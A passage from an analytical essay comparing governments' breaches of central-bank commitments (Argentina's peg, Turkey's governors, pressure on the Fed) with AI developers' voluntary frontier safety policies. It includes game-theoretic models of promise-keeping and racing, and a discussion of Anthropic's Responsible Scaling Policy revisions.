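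Part of the improvement would have come anyway, as supply chains recovered and energy prices fell. Stable survey answers may also mean that households rarely think about inflation ten years ahead, in which case the answers are weak evidence of trust. Expectations for the next year or two, which matter most for wages, did rise. The Fed's rate increases of 2022 and 2023 may have kept long-run expectations steady, but nobody could observe what people would have expected without them. Still, a year of inflation far above target did not by itself destroy the public's belief that the Fed would return to 2 percent, although the harsher models of reputation assume it would.

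## How governments have undone monetary commitments

Parliament made the Bank of England independent by an ordinary law, which a later Parliament could repeal. Bennett McCallum, in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), argued that the same weakness affects any contract between a government and its central bank. He wrote that such contracts "merely relocate" the problem, because a government with a motive to create surprise inflation still has that motive after signing and is responsible for enforcing the contract.

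In the worked example, Walsh's contract adds 2 units to the banker's loss for every point of inflation. If people trust the contract and set their wages for zero inflation, the government can then waive the penalty and let the banker inflate, which cuts that year's loss from 4 to 2.67. A bank with no contract gains the same 1.33 by breaking a promise that people believed.

Delegation therefore helps only if the government would lose more than it gains by undoing it. The table shows how much the government gains in the year it overrides each device and chooses inflation itself, when people had expected the device to hold.

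| Device | No shock | Shock of −4 | Shock of −12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law fixing inflation at zero | 1.33 | 5.33 | 21.33 |
| Conservative banker with a weight of 0.2 on output | 0.48 | 1.61 | 5.88 |
| Walsh's contract | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

If taking over means a loss of 3 for the government, it never overrides the contract, because the banker already responds to shocks as the government would and taking over would gain it only the boom. With the same loss, the government overrides the rigid law after any shock worse than −2.

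Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, replied to McCallum that political institutions can slow down the rewriting of a contract, reduce what the government gains from rewriting it, or prevent it. McCallum also doubted that a central bank needs a contract at all, since it is free to decline to inflate while still responding to slumps. In the worked example, that is good advice for a bank that people already trust, but a bank facing expectations of 2 percent inflation would first have to put the economy through a recession.

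### Argentina's one-to-one peg

Argentina's Congress adopted a rigid monetary law in March 1991, after consumer prices had risen more than 1,300 percent during 1990. The Convertibility Law fixed the exchange rate, which was one peso to the dollar from 1992, and required the central bank to hold foreign reserves against the money it issued. The bank could no longer print money freely to pay the government's bills, and anyone could check the exchange rate. Inflation fell to about 4 percent by 1994 and almost to zero in 1996.

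Congress could repeal the law by an ordinary vote, but repeal would have ruined a large part of the country. Households and firms, most of which earned pesos, had borrowed in dollars because they expected the peg to last. The peg survived a bank run in 1995, when depositors withdrew almost a fifth of their money. It was also popular, and Fernando de la Rúa, the opposition candidate who won the 1999 presidential election, promised to keep it.

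By then Argentina was in a slump. Brazil, its largest trading partner, had let its currency fall in January 1999, while the dollar was rising and the peso was rising with it. Argentina could regain its export markets only if wages and prices fell, which took years. Unemployment reached 18 percent in October 2001.

Argentina's government weakened its currency peg before abandoning it. In April 2001 President de la Rúa removed the central bank's governor, Pedro Pou, over allegations of misconduct, after Pou clashed with the economy minister. In June the government gave exporters a more favorable exchange rate. Depositors expected the peg to end and withdrew their money, and in December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. More than 30 people died in the unrest that followed. De la Rúa resigned, his successor stopped paying the public debt, and on January 6, 2002, Congress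 ended the peg.

By the middle of 2002 a dollar cost nearly four pesos. Prices rose by 41 percent that year and output fell by 11 percent. The government converted dollar deposits into pesos at 1.40 to the dollar but dollar loans at one to one, which left the banks with huge losses. The economy began growing quickly in 2003, so an earlier exit might well have done less damage. The harm that repeal would cause had delayed the end of the peg but not prevented it, and the damage grew during the delay.

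Argentina didn't replace the peg with an equally strong commitment. In 2010 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner dismissed another central bank governor, Martín Redrado, who had refused to hand over reserves to pay government debt. Annual inflation passed 200 percent in 2023.

### Turkey's governors

Turkey relied on an independent central bank. A 2001 law made price stability the bank's main objective, let it choose its own instruments, and gave the governor a five-year term with narrow grounds for dismissal. Parliament passed the law during a financial crisis, while the country was borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Romelli (2021) finds that countries receiving an IMF loan tend to make their central banks more independent. Turkish inflation fell from 68 percent in 2001 to single digits by 2004.

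President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan held that high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what most economists believe. After Turkey moved to a presidential system in 2018, he could appoint and dismiss central bank governors by decree. In July 2019 he dismissed Murat Çetinkaya, who had kept the bank's interest rate at 24 percent, and told members of his party that the governor had ignored requests to cut it. Çetinkaya's successor lasted 16 months. The next governor, Naci Ağbal, raised the rate to 19 percent. In March 2021, two days after the last increase, Erdoğan dismissed him after less than five months in the job.

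Dismissing a governor required only a decree. No outsider had to consent, just as none has to consent when an AI developer revises its own safety policy. But investors sold the lira, which fell by as much as 15 percent when markets opened after Ağbal's dismissal. The new governor cut the policy rate from 19 to 14 percent between September and December 2021 while inflation was rising, and the lira lost more than 40 percent of its value against the dollar that year. Inflation reached 85.5 percent in October 2022, when the policy rate was 10.5 percent.

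Energy prices and the pandemic raised inflation everywhere, but in most rich countries it peaked at around 10 percent. Turkey also benefited from its inflation, at least for a time. Output grew by about 11 percent in 2021, partly as a rebound from the pandemic, and about 5 percent in 2022. Erdoğan won re-election in May 2023. He then appointed a governor who raised the interest rate from 8.5 to 45 percent in about eight months, but inflation was still about 31 percent at the end of 2025.

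### What presidential pressure did to American prices

A government can also undo a commitment by pressuring central bankers, without dismissing anyone or changing a law. The Federal Reserve kept its full legal independence while Richard Nixon pressed its chairman, Arthur Burns, for easier money before the 1972 election. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) estimates the effects of such pressure, using more than 800 meetings and calls between presidents and Fed officials recorded in presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016. Nixon had 160 of these, including 34 with Burns in the second half of 1971, while Bill Clinton had 6 in eight years.

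A president may also call the Fed chairman for advice during a recession, so the number of contacts doesn't measure pressure directly. Drechsel used a quarterly statistical model of the economy to look for shocks that raised the number of contacts, lowered interest rates and raised prices at once. He also required that such a shock be the main reason for the jump in contacts in late 1971, which historians attribute to Nixon's campaign.

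Ten extra contacts in one quarter are associated with an interest rate about one percentage point lower at first and a price level about 4 percent higher after several years. Half of Nixon's contacts in those two quarters is 17, and Drechsel calculates that this much pressure over six months would raise prices by about 7 percent over a decade. He finds little sign that output or employment rises. Expected inflation rises much more than after an ordinary interest rate cut, and the effect on prices is stronger when newspapers are discussing the pressure. Barro and Gordon's model predicts this result when people expect a boom and set their wages accordingly.

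Drechsel's findings are the size and persistence of the rise in prices and the absence of a boom. He assumed from the start that pressure raises prices at first. Much else happened in 1971, including the end of the dollar's link to gold, but when he looked for a general inflationary shock in that year without using the data on contacts, prices rose only briefly. His main results were similar after he added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s. Even so, most of the evidence comes from two decades, and the method covers only pressure that was followed by lower interest rates, so it can't show what happens when the Fed refuses.

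### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

Since 2025, President Donald Trump has repeatedly demanded lower interest rates from the Federal Reserve. On August 25, 2025, he told Lisa Cook, one of the seven members of the Fed's board, that he was removing her. No president had tried to remove a Fed governor before. The director of the federal housing finance agency had accused Cook of claiming two homes as her main residence on mortgage applications in 2021, before she joined the Fed. She denies fraud, and prosecutors have not charged her.

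The Federal Reserve Act gives governors 14-year terms and allows the president to remove them only "for cause". Cook sued, and lower courts kept her in office. The Supreme Court decided her case on June 29, 2026, the same day it decided the case of Rebecca Slaughter, whom Trump had dismissed from the Federal Trade Commission.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the law protecting Federal Trade Commission members from dismissal was unconstitutional. Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* explains that this overturned the 1935 precedent that had protected the independence of such agencies. Presidents can now dismiss the heads of most of them at will.

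The Court made an exception for the Fed in *Trump v. Cook*, by 5 to 4. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority held that courts can review a president's reasons for removing a governor and keep her in office during the review, and that she must receive notice and a chance to respond before being removed. It upheld the for-cause protection itself because the founders had kept the first national banks away from political control, and it considered the Fed a descendant of those banks.

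The decision is narrower than this suggests, because it concerned only whether Cook could stay while her lawsuit continued. She won because Trump had given her no proper hearing. The majority declined to define "cause" but required a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. A footnote left Trump free to try again with the right procedure. The 5 to 4 vote overstates the opposition to the Fed's protection, though. Of the four dissenters, only Clarence Thomas said he would strike it down if he reached the question. The others objected mainly to deciding so much so early in the case.

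Trump tried again to remove Cook. In a memorandum dated October 7, he set up a "committee of inquiry" of Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, and two other officials he had appointed. The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reports that the committee was to hold a closed four-hour hearing at the White House on November 5 and advise him whether there was cause to remove her. Cook's lawyers replied that she would be at official meetings in Europe that day. *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that they also called the committee biased.

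The hearing was moved from November to December 14 (Ballard Spahr, *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook*, 2026). In mid-November, Cook's lawyers said she would not attend, although the committee had warned that it might hold her absence against her (Los Angeles Times, *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). She was still in office then, and a district court had not yet decided whether the accusation amounts to cause for removal.

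The Fed has not set interest rates as the president wished. It raised them on September 16 by a unanimous vote, under a chairman Trump had chosen. Removing Cook would let him fill one more seat on a committee with 12 voters, subject to Senate confirmation. The threat to the other governors may matter more, because a governor who votes for higher rates now knows that somebody may look through her old mortgage papers. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that the public loses if a president can "intimidate members of the Federal Reserve into doing his bidding".

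### What made some devices last

The number of people who must agree to a change explains part of the difference. In Turkey, one person's agreement was enough. In the United States, a president needs either a cause for removal that judges will accept or a majority in Congress to rewrite the law, and the Senate must confirm any replacement. Giordani and Spagnolo use the European Central Bank (ECB) as their example of credible delegation. Its independence rests on a treaty that can be changed only if every member state of the European Union agrees, so no single government can threaten the bank into lowering interest rates.

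But Germany's Bundesbank had much weaker legal protection than Turkey's central bank. Its independence came from an ordinary law, which parliament could have changed by a simple majority. In 1997 the finance minister wanted the bank to revalue its gold, which would have given him money to reduce the deficit before the euro arrived. The bank refused in public, and he gave way within about a week. German voters disliked inflation enough to make a fight with the Bundesbank a bad idea. Turkey's stricter law had too little public support to sustain it.

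Public support wasn't enough to preserve Argentina's currency peg, which voters favored until the economic hardship became too great. The peg had no provision for a shock as large as Brazil's devaluation. New Zealand, by contrast, has changed its inflation-targeting arrangement several times. It widened the target range from 0 to 2 percent to 0 to 3 percent in 1996, raised the bottom of the range to 1 percent in 2002, added employment to the central bank's goals in 2018 and removed it in 2023. It made each change publicly and kept a published target throughout.

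*Inflation Targeting*, an article on the New Zealand and Canadian cases, points out that a goal written into law is harder for a government to change because the public can see it happen. Nixon avoided that scrutiny by pressing Burns mostly in private. But scrutiny does not always stop a government. Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal openly, and investors sold the lira at once, but he was willing to accept a weaker currency.

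### The democratic objection

If no elected government can undo a monetary commitment, voters can't undo it either. Conzutti (2025), in *The Euro as a Constitutional Currency*, makes this complaint about the ECB, arguing that choices about money are political and that writing them into the treaties removed them from democratic debate. Palley (2019), in *Central Bank Independence*, goes further and says that independence is meant to entrench the interests behind free-market economics. He has a point that interest rates aren't neutral, since a disinflation like Volcker's puts some people out of work and raises the value of other people's bonds.

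The objection also appears in the dispute over the Fed. In 2024, Stephen Miran co-wrote a report that called the Fed's independence an outdated "shibboleth" and proposed shorter terms for its governors. Trump later nominated Miran, a White House economist, to the Fed's board. At his confirmation hearing, Miran praised independence but defended the report's proposals, arguing that democratic oversight matters (Mena, 2025, *Trump’s Fed pick grilled over his ability to distance himself*).

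The usual reply is that elected politicians should choose the goal and leave the central bank to reach it. McCallum (2010), in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, proposed that Congress pick a price index and give the Fed the technical task of keeping it constant. He wanted to keep politicians out of that task because lower interest rates create jobs within two or three months, while the inflation follows after one or two years. Anyone facing an election is therefore tempted to take the jobs and leave the inflation to a successor. Brookings' *Central Bank Independence*, a lecture, similarly finds New Zealand's system democratic enough because the bank controls its instruments but not its goal.

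Some evidence suggests that the two aims support each other. *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, which covers 155 countries from 1972 to 2023, finds that greater independence improves monetary discipline most in democracies that hold their central banks publicly accountable.

The reply works well for New Zealand and Britain, where ministers have a say in the target and can change it openly, but less well for the two most powerful central banks. The treaties require the ECB to keep prices stable, but the bank itself defined this as 2 percent inflation. The Fed chose its own 2 percent target in 2012, under a law that lists maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates as goals without giving a number for any of them. Congress could set the number by law but never has.

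## Whether AI developers face the same temptation

Even the Fed and the ECB rely on other agencies to measure inflation. AI developers have more freedom. They write their own safety conditions, run many of the tests themselves and judge whether the results oblige them to stop. They make this judgment at each expansion decision, meaning a choice to train, release or widen the use of a system beyond its present limits. A developer's frontier safety policy is the published document that sets out which capabilities or risks require which safeguards before it expands.

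Twelve developers had a frontier AI safety policy in December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. All twelve described how they would update the policy.

### If-then commitments

These policies are based on if-then commitments, in which a developer commits to delaying the release or further development of a model with a certain capability until certain safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington.

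In Karnofsky's example, the capability is talking someone through the production and release of a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a person with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, who would have a better than 10 percent chance of success with the model's help. A developer with such a model must prevent determined users from getting this advice. It must also make it very hard for terrorists to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If it can't do both, it shouldn't release the model or even store it. Karnofsky thought that people who expect such models soon and people who expect them never could both accept this, since it requires little more than testing until a model comes close to having the capability.

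In central banking terms, this is a rule, and calling it a commitment doesn't make it one. Karnofsky wrote that nobody should expect voluntary promises to stop companies from "racing toward large commercial opportunities" in the long run, and that regulation would have to back the promises.

He also suggested an escape clause, which would free a developer from its promise if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model. Flood and Isard wanted central banks to face a penalty for using such a clause. METR's original proposal, which Karnofsky (2026) quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, relied on embarrassment as the deterrent, because a developer using the clause would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

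### Who plays the part of the wage-setters

Governments are the counterpart to wage-setters, who have to act before the central bank does. A law takes years to write, and a government that trusts developers to stop in time has less reason to start writing one. It may also have good reasons to wait. A second paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the dilemma of policymakers who face serious but poorly understood risks and could easily regulate too early.

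A government might leave developers alone, though, because its attention has turned to growth, whether or not it believes their promises. Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the G7 countries' 2025 statement on AI and prosperity doesn't contain the word "safety".

There is some direct evidence that people close to the industry relied on a promise. In the comments on Karnofsky's 2026 post, a critic of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that its employees had said more than a dozen times that the company's policy bound them to the mast. The critic thought this had led people working on AI safety to make strategic mistakes, because they assumed that Anthropic could protect its models from foreign governments. Another commenter, who had discussed that level of security with funders and policy institutes, had never heard anyone mention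 Anthropic's policy. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, replied that the policy always allowed revisions, but he accepted that the company is responsible for the impression that it was binding.

Customers and investors are less like the public in the monetary models. A firm that builds its products on an AI system loses if the developer cuts corners and the system causes harm, but it also loses if the developer keeps a safety promise by withholding the next version. Investors usually gain from an early release. They may value the promise because it lowers the chance of a scandal, but their money also gives the developer a reason to break it.

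Unlike a wage-setter, a government is a single large player that can threaten, bargain and change its mind. But it reacts slowly, and a developer can release a system in a day.

### One promise and one decision

Suppose a developer promises not to let its system operate customers' bank accounts until outside testers have tried for three months to make it steal and failed. The public, acting through its government, first chooses between strict oversight, which requires a licence for every expansion, and light oversight, which relies on the promise. The developer then decides whether to wait. The payoffs in the table are invented, and higher numbers are better, unlike with the central bank's losses.

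| Oversight | What the developer does | Developer's payoff | Public's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Waits for a licence | 3 | 3 |
| Light | Keeps its condition | 6 | 6 |
| Light | Expands early | 9 | 1 |

Solving the game starts with the last decision, which is the developer's. Under light oversight the developer gets 6 if it waits and 9 if it expands early, so it expands early. The public anticipates this, expecting 1 from light oversight and 3 from strict, so it chooses strict oversight. Both sides end up with 3 when they could have had 6. The option to expand early leaves the developer worse off, and it would give up as much as 3 to have that option removed.

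Light oversight is the better choice for the public if it thinks the developer is more than 40 percent likely to wait. At 40 percent, light oversight has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3, the same as strict oversight.

This problem differs from Kydland and Prescott's in one respect, because their policymaker wants what the public wants, while this developer wants its own 9 and leaves the public with 1. If it gave the public's payoff the same weight as its own, it would keep its promise, because the total would be 12 rather than 10. But good intentions don't always solve the problem. Suppose early expansion gives the developer 11 and the public 2, because the system is very useful to the people who pay for it and the risks fall on others. The total is now 13, so a developer that wants the greatest total expands early. The public still prefers the 3 it gets under strict oversight,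 so it chooses that, and the total falls to 6. A developer that believes its systems do more good than harm can therefore face the same temptation as a benevolent central bank.

### What repetition adds

Suppose the developer faces a decision like this with every new model, and the public keeps oversight light until the developer breaks a promise, then keeps it strict from then on. By breaking its promise, the developer gains 3 now but loses 3 in every later round. With q as the discount factor again, the developer keeps its promise if 3q/(1 − q) is at least 3, so q must be at least 0.5. If early expansion pays 15 instead of 9, the gain is 9 and q must be at least 0.75.

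These figures assume that the public notices a broken promise at once. If the public takes two rounds to notice, the developer collects the higher payoff twice, and the thresholds rise to 0.71 and 0.87. If the public forgives after one round of strict oversight, the promise fails at any q below 1, as in Barro and Gordon's linear model.

The penalty in this game is strict oversight, so disbelief alone does not punish the developer. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, reported that many close observers saw a broken promise and that some had stopped believing such promises from any developer. Unless those observers also change the law, take their business elsewhere or resign, the developer keeps its gain. If one company's breach makes people distrust all developers, the others have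 less reputation to protect.

### Four reasons for dropping a promise

A developer that abandons its condition on bank accounts after one month could have any of four reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Others may have already relied on the promise. The government has shelved its licensing bill and would need two years to revive it. The tests have gone as everyone expected, no rival has appeared, and the developer's managers have the same goals as before, but they would rather not wait now that the bill is gone. Of the four cases, only this one is Kydland and Prescott's problem, and it calls for a commitment device in place before anyone relies on the promise. Money and Banking observes that a later policymaker needs both the means and the motive to renege, so a device can work on either. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could convince its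 adversaries that it wouldn't use an AI advantage to overpower them, makes a similar distinction between costly signals and guarantees that remove an option.

The developer's preferences may have shifted under pressure. If a funding round is going badly, revenue this quarter can look more important than it did when the company wrote its policy. The company would be tempted to break its promise even if nobody had heard of it, which makes it more like Strotz's consumer than like a central bank. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that shareholder pressure prevents companies from credibly promising to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement, even if they mean well. The remedy is to give the decision to someone the pressure doesn't reach, much as governments took interest rate decisions away from ministers facing an election.

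If a rival has already released a system that operates bank accounts, a developer that waits loses customers and may not make anyone safer. If the rival's release lowers the developer's payoff for keeping its promise from 6 to 2, the developer breaks the promise however much it cares about the future, since it would get 3 even under strict oversight. Binding this developer more tightly wouldn't help, so the remedy has to cover its rivals too.

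Finally, new information may have arrived. After a month, the testers might find a simple fix that makes the other two months pointless. Fischer's definition excludes such cases from time inconsistency, and the sensible remedy is a procedure for revising the rule. Karnofsky gives this reason the most weight. He argues that AI changes too quickly for anyone to write good binding promises far ahead, and that a bad promise can force a company to put its effort into the wrong precautions. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a promise is wrong.

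But outsiders often can't tell which reason is the real one. A developer that wants to expand can always say it has learned something, just as a central bank that wants a boom can claim a bad shock. A useful test is whether the public would have accepted the exception if the developer had written it into the original promise. People would accept "unless the testers find a complete fix sooner". They might accept "unless a competitor releases first", though they would then rely on the promise less. Nobody would accept "unless the government has stopped working on its bill by then".

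### Models of the race

Several recent models cover cases where rivals are the main reason for not waiting. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind in a simplified AI race led players to develop less safely. The researchers hadn't registered the analyses behind this result in advance, and the race was short. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a real developer's failures can hurt others.

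In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed speed in between. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

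The outcome depends on how the danger compares with two numbers:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The first number is how much faster each firm's profits grow if both race than if both keep pace with safety research. The second is how much faster one firm's profits grow if it races while its rival's speed stays the same. The second number is larger because the firm ignores the harm it does to its rival.

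In one example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, which puts the two thresholds for the danger at 0.5 and 1. The danger is measured as a rate of disaster per arbitrary unit of time. Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown. Above 1, holding back is an equilibrium and an unconditional race isn't. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. With the danger at 0.9, both firms would be better off holding back together. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

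The firms in this model make no promises. In the middle range, each holds back because it expects that abandoning the slowdown would start a permanent race. The same kind of threat sustains low inflation in Barro and Gordon's reputation model. The threat works only if each firm would always prefer a lasting joint slowdown to a lasting race, and it is weaker if a firm can hide its progress. A firm that keeps new models internal for a while before release can build a lead before its rival reacts, so in the middle range the slowdown survives only if that delay is short enough.

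Whether real developers are in the middle range is disputed. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which every player would be better off if all of them held back. He thought that some companies close behind the leaders would see a leader's pause as an opportunity. In the model, such a firm thinks the danger is below the lower number and wants a race, so the threat of one can't deter it. By September, as Fudenberg and Koh note, the heads of several leading American developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had voiced support for slowing down. Such statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what the companies would do if their rivals actually paused.

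Their model also counts a disaster only as lost profit. They point out that firms that cared about the wider damage would find it easier to hold back. In the model, the risk of an accident that hurt many people but left the firms in business wouldn't restrain them at all.

Promises play a larger part in an older model, from *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021). Teams race for a large prize, and a team that skips precautions moves faster but may lose everything in an accident. If the race is short and skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, skipping them is better for the teams as a group when the chance of an accident is below about 33 percent. Above about 78 percent, teams choose to take precautions. Between the two, all the teams would do better if everyone took precautions, but the teams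 that skip them win and others copy them.

Punishing every careless team would help in the middle range, but it would also discourage worthwhile risks below it. Han and colleagues instead let two teams sign a mutual promise to be careful, and only those who sign and then cheat are punished. Careful teams sign, and race against any team that won't. This makes racing rarer in the middle range without discouraging it where it is harmless. But the sanction has to be effective. If punishing a cheater hurts the punisher as much as the cheater, some teams sign and race anyway. The model also assumes that teams can see who cheated.

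### The regulator's promise

In the repeated game, the public also has to follow through, by keeping oversight strict after a breach even though both sides would do better by starting again. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask Kydland and Prescott's question about the regulator of a new technology. The firm in their model may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. Scaling the technology up teaches people about its dangers but can't be undone. People also learn something by waiting, but that delays the benefits.

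They show that the regulator should cap how far the firm may scale up in each period, at the level the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. The cap changes as evidence comes in, and below it the firm can do as it likes. This policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows or wants. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator never has a reason to abandon later.

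So a regulator in their model can choose a new cap each period without facing the central bank's time-inconsistency problem, because it has nothing to gain by announcing one cap and setting another. That result depends on the regulator sharing society's aims and being able to enforce the cap, so it doesn't apply to a developer setting its own limits.

### Where the analogy fails

Statistical agencies publish an inflation rate every month, but nobody publishes a measure of how much an AI model would help a novice make a weapon. Measuring this directly would involve making the weapon, so developers use easier tests, such as asking the model questions about biology. Karnofsky warned in a 2024 essay that a model that fails such a test might pass with better prompts, more training or extra tools, and that a model that passes might have memorized similar questions.

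Evidence about a model's risk can stay unclear for a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a randomized trial. For that whole period, a promise to stop when the risk is high would have let the company continue, while a promise to stop unless the risk is low would have required it to stop. He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to find that its models were below the next threshold, though he doesn't think it made unreasonable calls. A central bank can miss its inflation target, but it can't meet the target by deciding that inflation was lower than measured.

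This weakens reputation and contracts, the two usual ways to enforce a promise. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that contracts are also incomplete and expensive to enforce.

Reputation also depends on the game being likely to continue. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race that lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. Once the race can end, q is at most 0.8, which would still be enough to sustain the promise in the game above. Developers release models often, but they may cross a dangerous threshold only a few times, and the stakes probably rise each time. If the payoff from early expansion eventually reaches 27, q has to be at least 0.875. When everyone can see that a later prize will be too big to resist, the promise can fail in the earlier rounds too, as a governor's promise can when everyone knows which year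 will be their last.

The possibility of irreversible harm is a bigger difference. When a central bank breaks its promise, prices rise within a year or two, and people adjust. Suppose the public's payoff of 1 from early expansion is an average. In 99 cases out of 100 the system works well and the public gets 11, and in the remaining case a disaster happens and the public loses 989. The average is still 1, so the public should still want the developer to wait. But almost every time the developer breaks its promise, the public will see a better result than the 6 it gets when the developer waits. It will probably conclude that the condition was too strict, and it will have no reason to punish anyone until the disaster happens, when punishment is too late.

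Workers who distrust a central bank can also protect themselves when they set their wages, but distrusting an AI developer doesn't protect someone who falls ill because its model helped a terrorist. That person's government may have had no say over the oversight or the promise. A developer that never made a promise could do the same harm, and a remedy that only makes promises credible wouldn't prevent it.

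## What AI developers have done with their own safety commitments

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic's own models were then at level 2. Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic committed to pausing the scaling of its models, or delaying their release, whenever it couldn't yet follow the safety procedures for the level they had reached. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that they were very clear.

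### Changes before 2026

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its safety requirements if another developer reached a dangerous capability, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The other developer's conduct had to pose a serious risk to the world, to which Anthropic's own models would add little. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own contribution, and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate.

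In May 2025 Anthropic put its level 3 safeguards into effect for a new model, Claude Opus 4. About a week earlier, it had dropped its security standard's requirement to protect the model's weights from employees who already had access to the systems that handle them. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people had thought Anthropic was aiming for that protection, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. If he is right, Anthropic had learned something about what it could achieve, which is a good reason to change a rule. But it made the change only when the requirement was about to apply to a product it wanted to release, and commercial pressure could have led to the same revision.

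### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, says the biggest change is the move away from implied promises to pause unilaterally.

In the old policy, a single list of thresholds and safeguards served as advice to the whole industry, as the basis for public risk assessments and as a target for Anthropic's own staff. Version 3.0 separates these roles. The safeguards that Anthropic thinks would keep the risk low worldwide are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's Risk Reports describe how dangerous its models are, including those it uses only internally. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company considers ambitious but achievable. Anthropic can change these goals, though it says it will try not to weaken them just because it failed to meet them.

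Anthropic can now go ahead with a high-risk model, but it must document its reasoning in a Risk Report. In the report, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky thought the next set of targets was out of reach. They applied to models that could give more serious help with weapons than level 3 covered, or that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's staff generally understood that such models would require protection against hackers working for a state. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching these capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the protection ready by then unless Anthropic paused development, possibly for years, or let only a few customers use its models. He cites the research institute RAND, which had concluded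 that the highest level of security was not yet possible. Anthropic's teams could either try long shots that would probably waste their effort or make small improvements and hope that the deadline didn't arrive.

The targets also distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If it declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which Karnofsky expected to hurt the company badly and do the public little good. This created the pressure he described, which affected judgements of the safeguards as well as the models. He expects Anthropic to be more honest in its Risk Reports because a bad finding no longer carries an automatic penalty. This is a good argument against letting a company judge itself under a strict rule, but it doesn't show that the rule had to be dropped, because Anthropic could have kept it and let someone else judge the models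 and safeguards.

His third reason was that rivals wouldn't follow, which is also why he denies that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. He expected that if Anthropic stopped alone to raise the alarm, it would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company's proposal that everyone slow down is more convincing if the company is still in the lead. He can imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, and has described some in a private document, but he has little confidence that anyone could define them well enough to base a commitment on them.

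He thinks the old policy partly succeeded. It set a goal of making models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate, and he believes they did because the company had publicly declared the goal. He thinks the goal worked because it was difficult but turned out to be achievable.

Karnofsky says the revision was mainly about learning from design flaws, but some of what he cites was not new. He writes that when he promoted the original policies, he already thought nobody could make weights safe from state hackers if powerful AI came very soon. He had assumed that companies would object to targets they couldn't meet, and that they would work something out if it came to that. He also says the lack of political support for strong regulation was not a recent discovery. He says he was surprised, though,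 that people treated the policy as a firm commitment that Anthropic could hardly revise.

### Why Anthropic didn't use an escape clause

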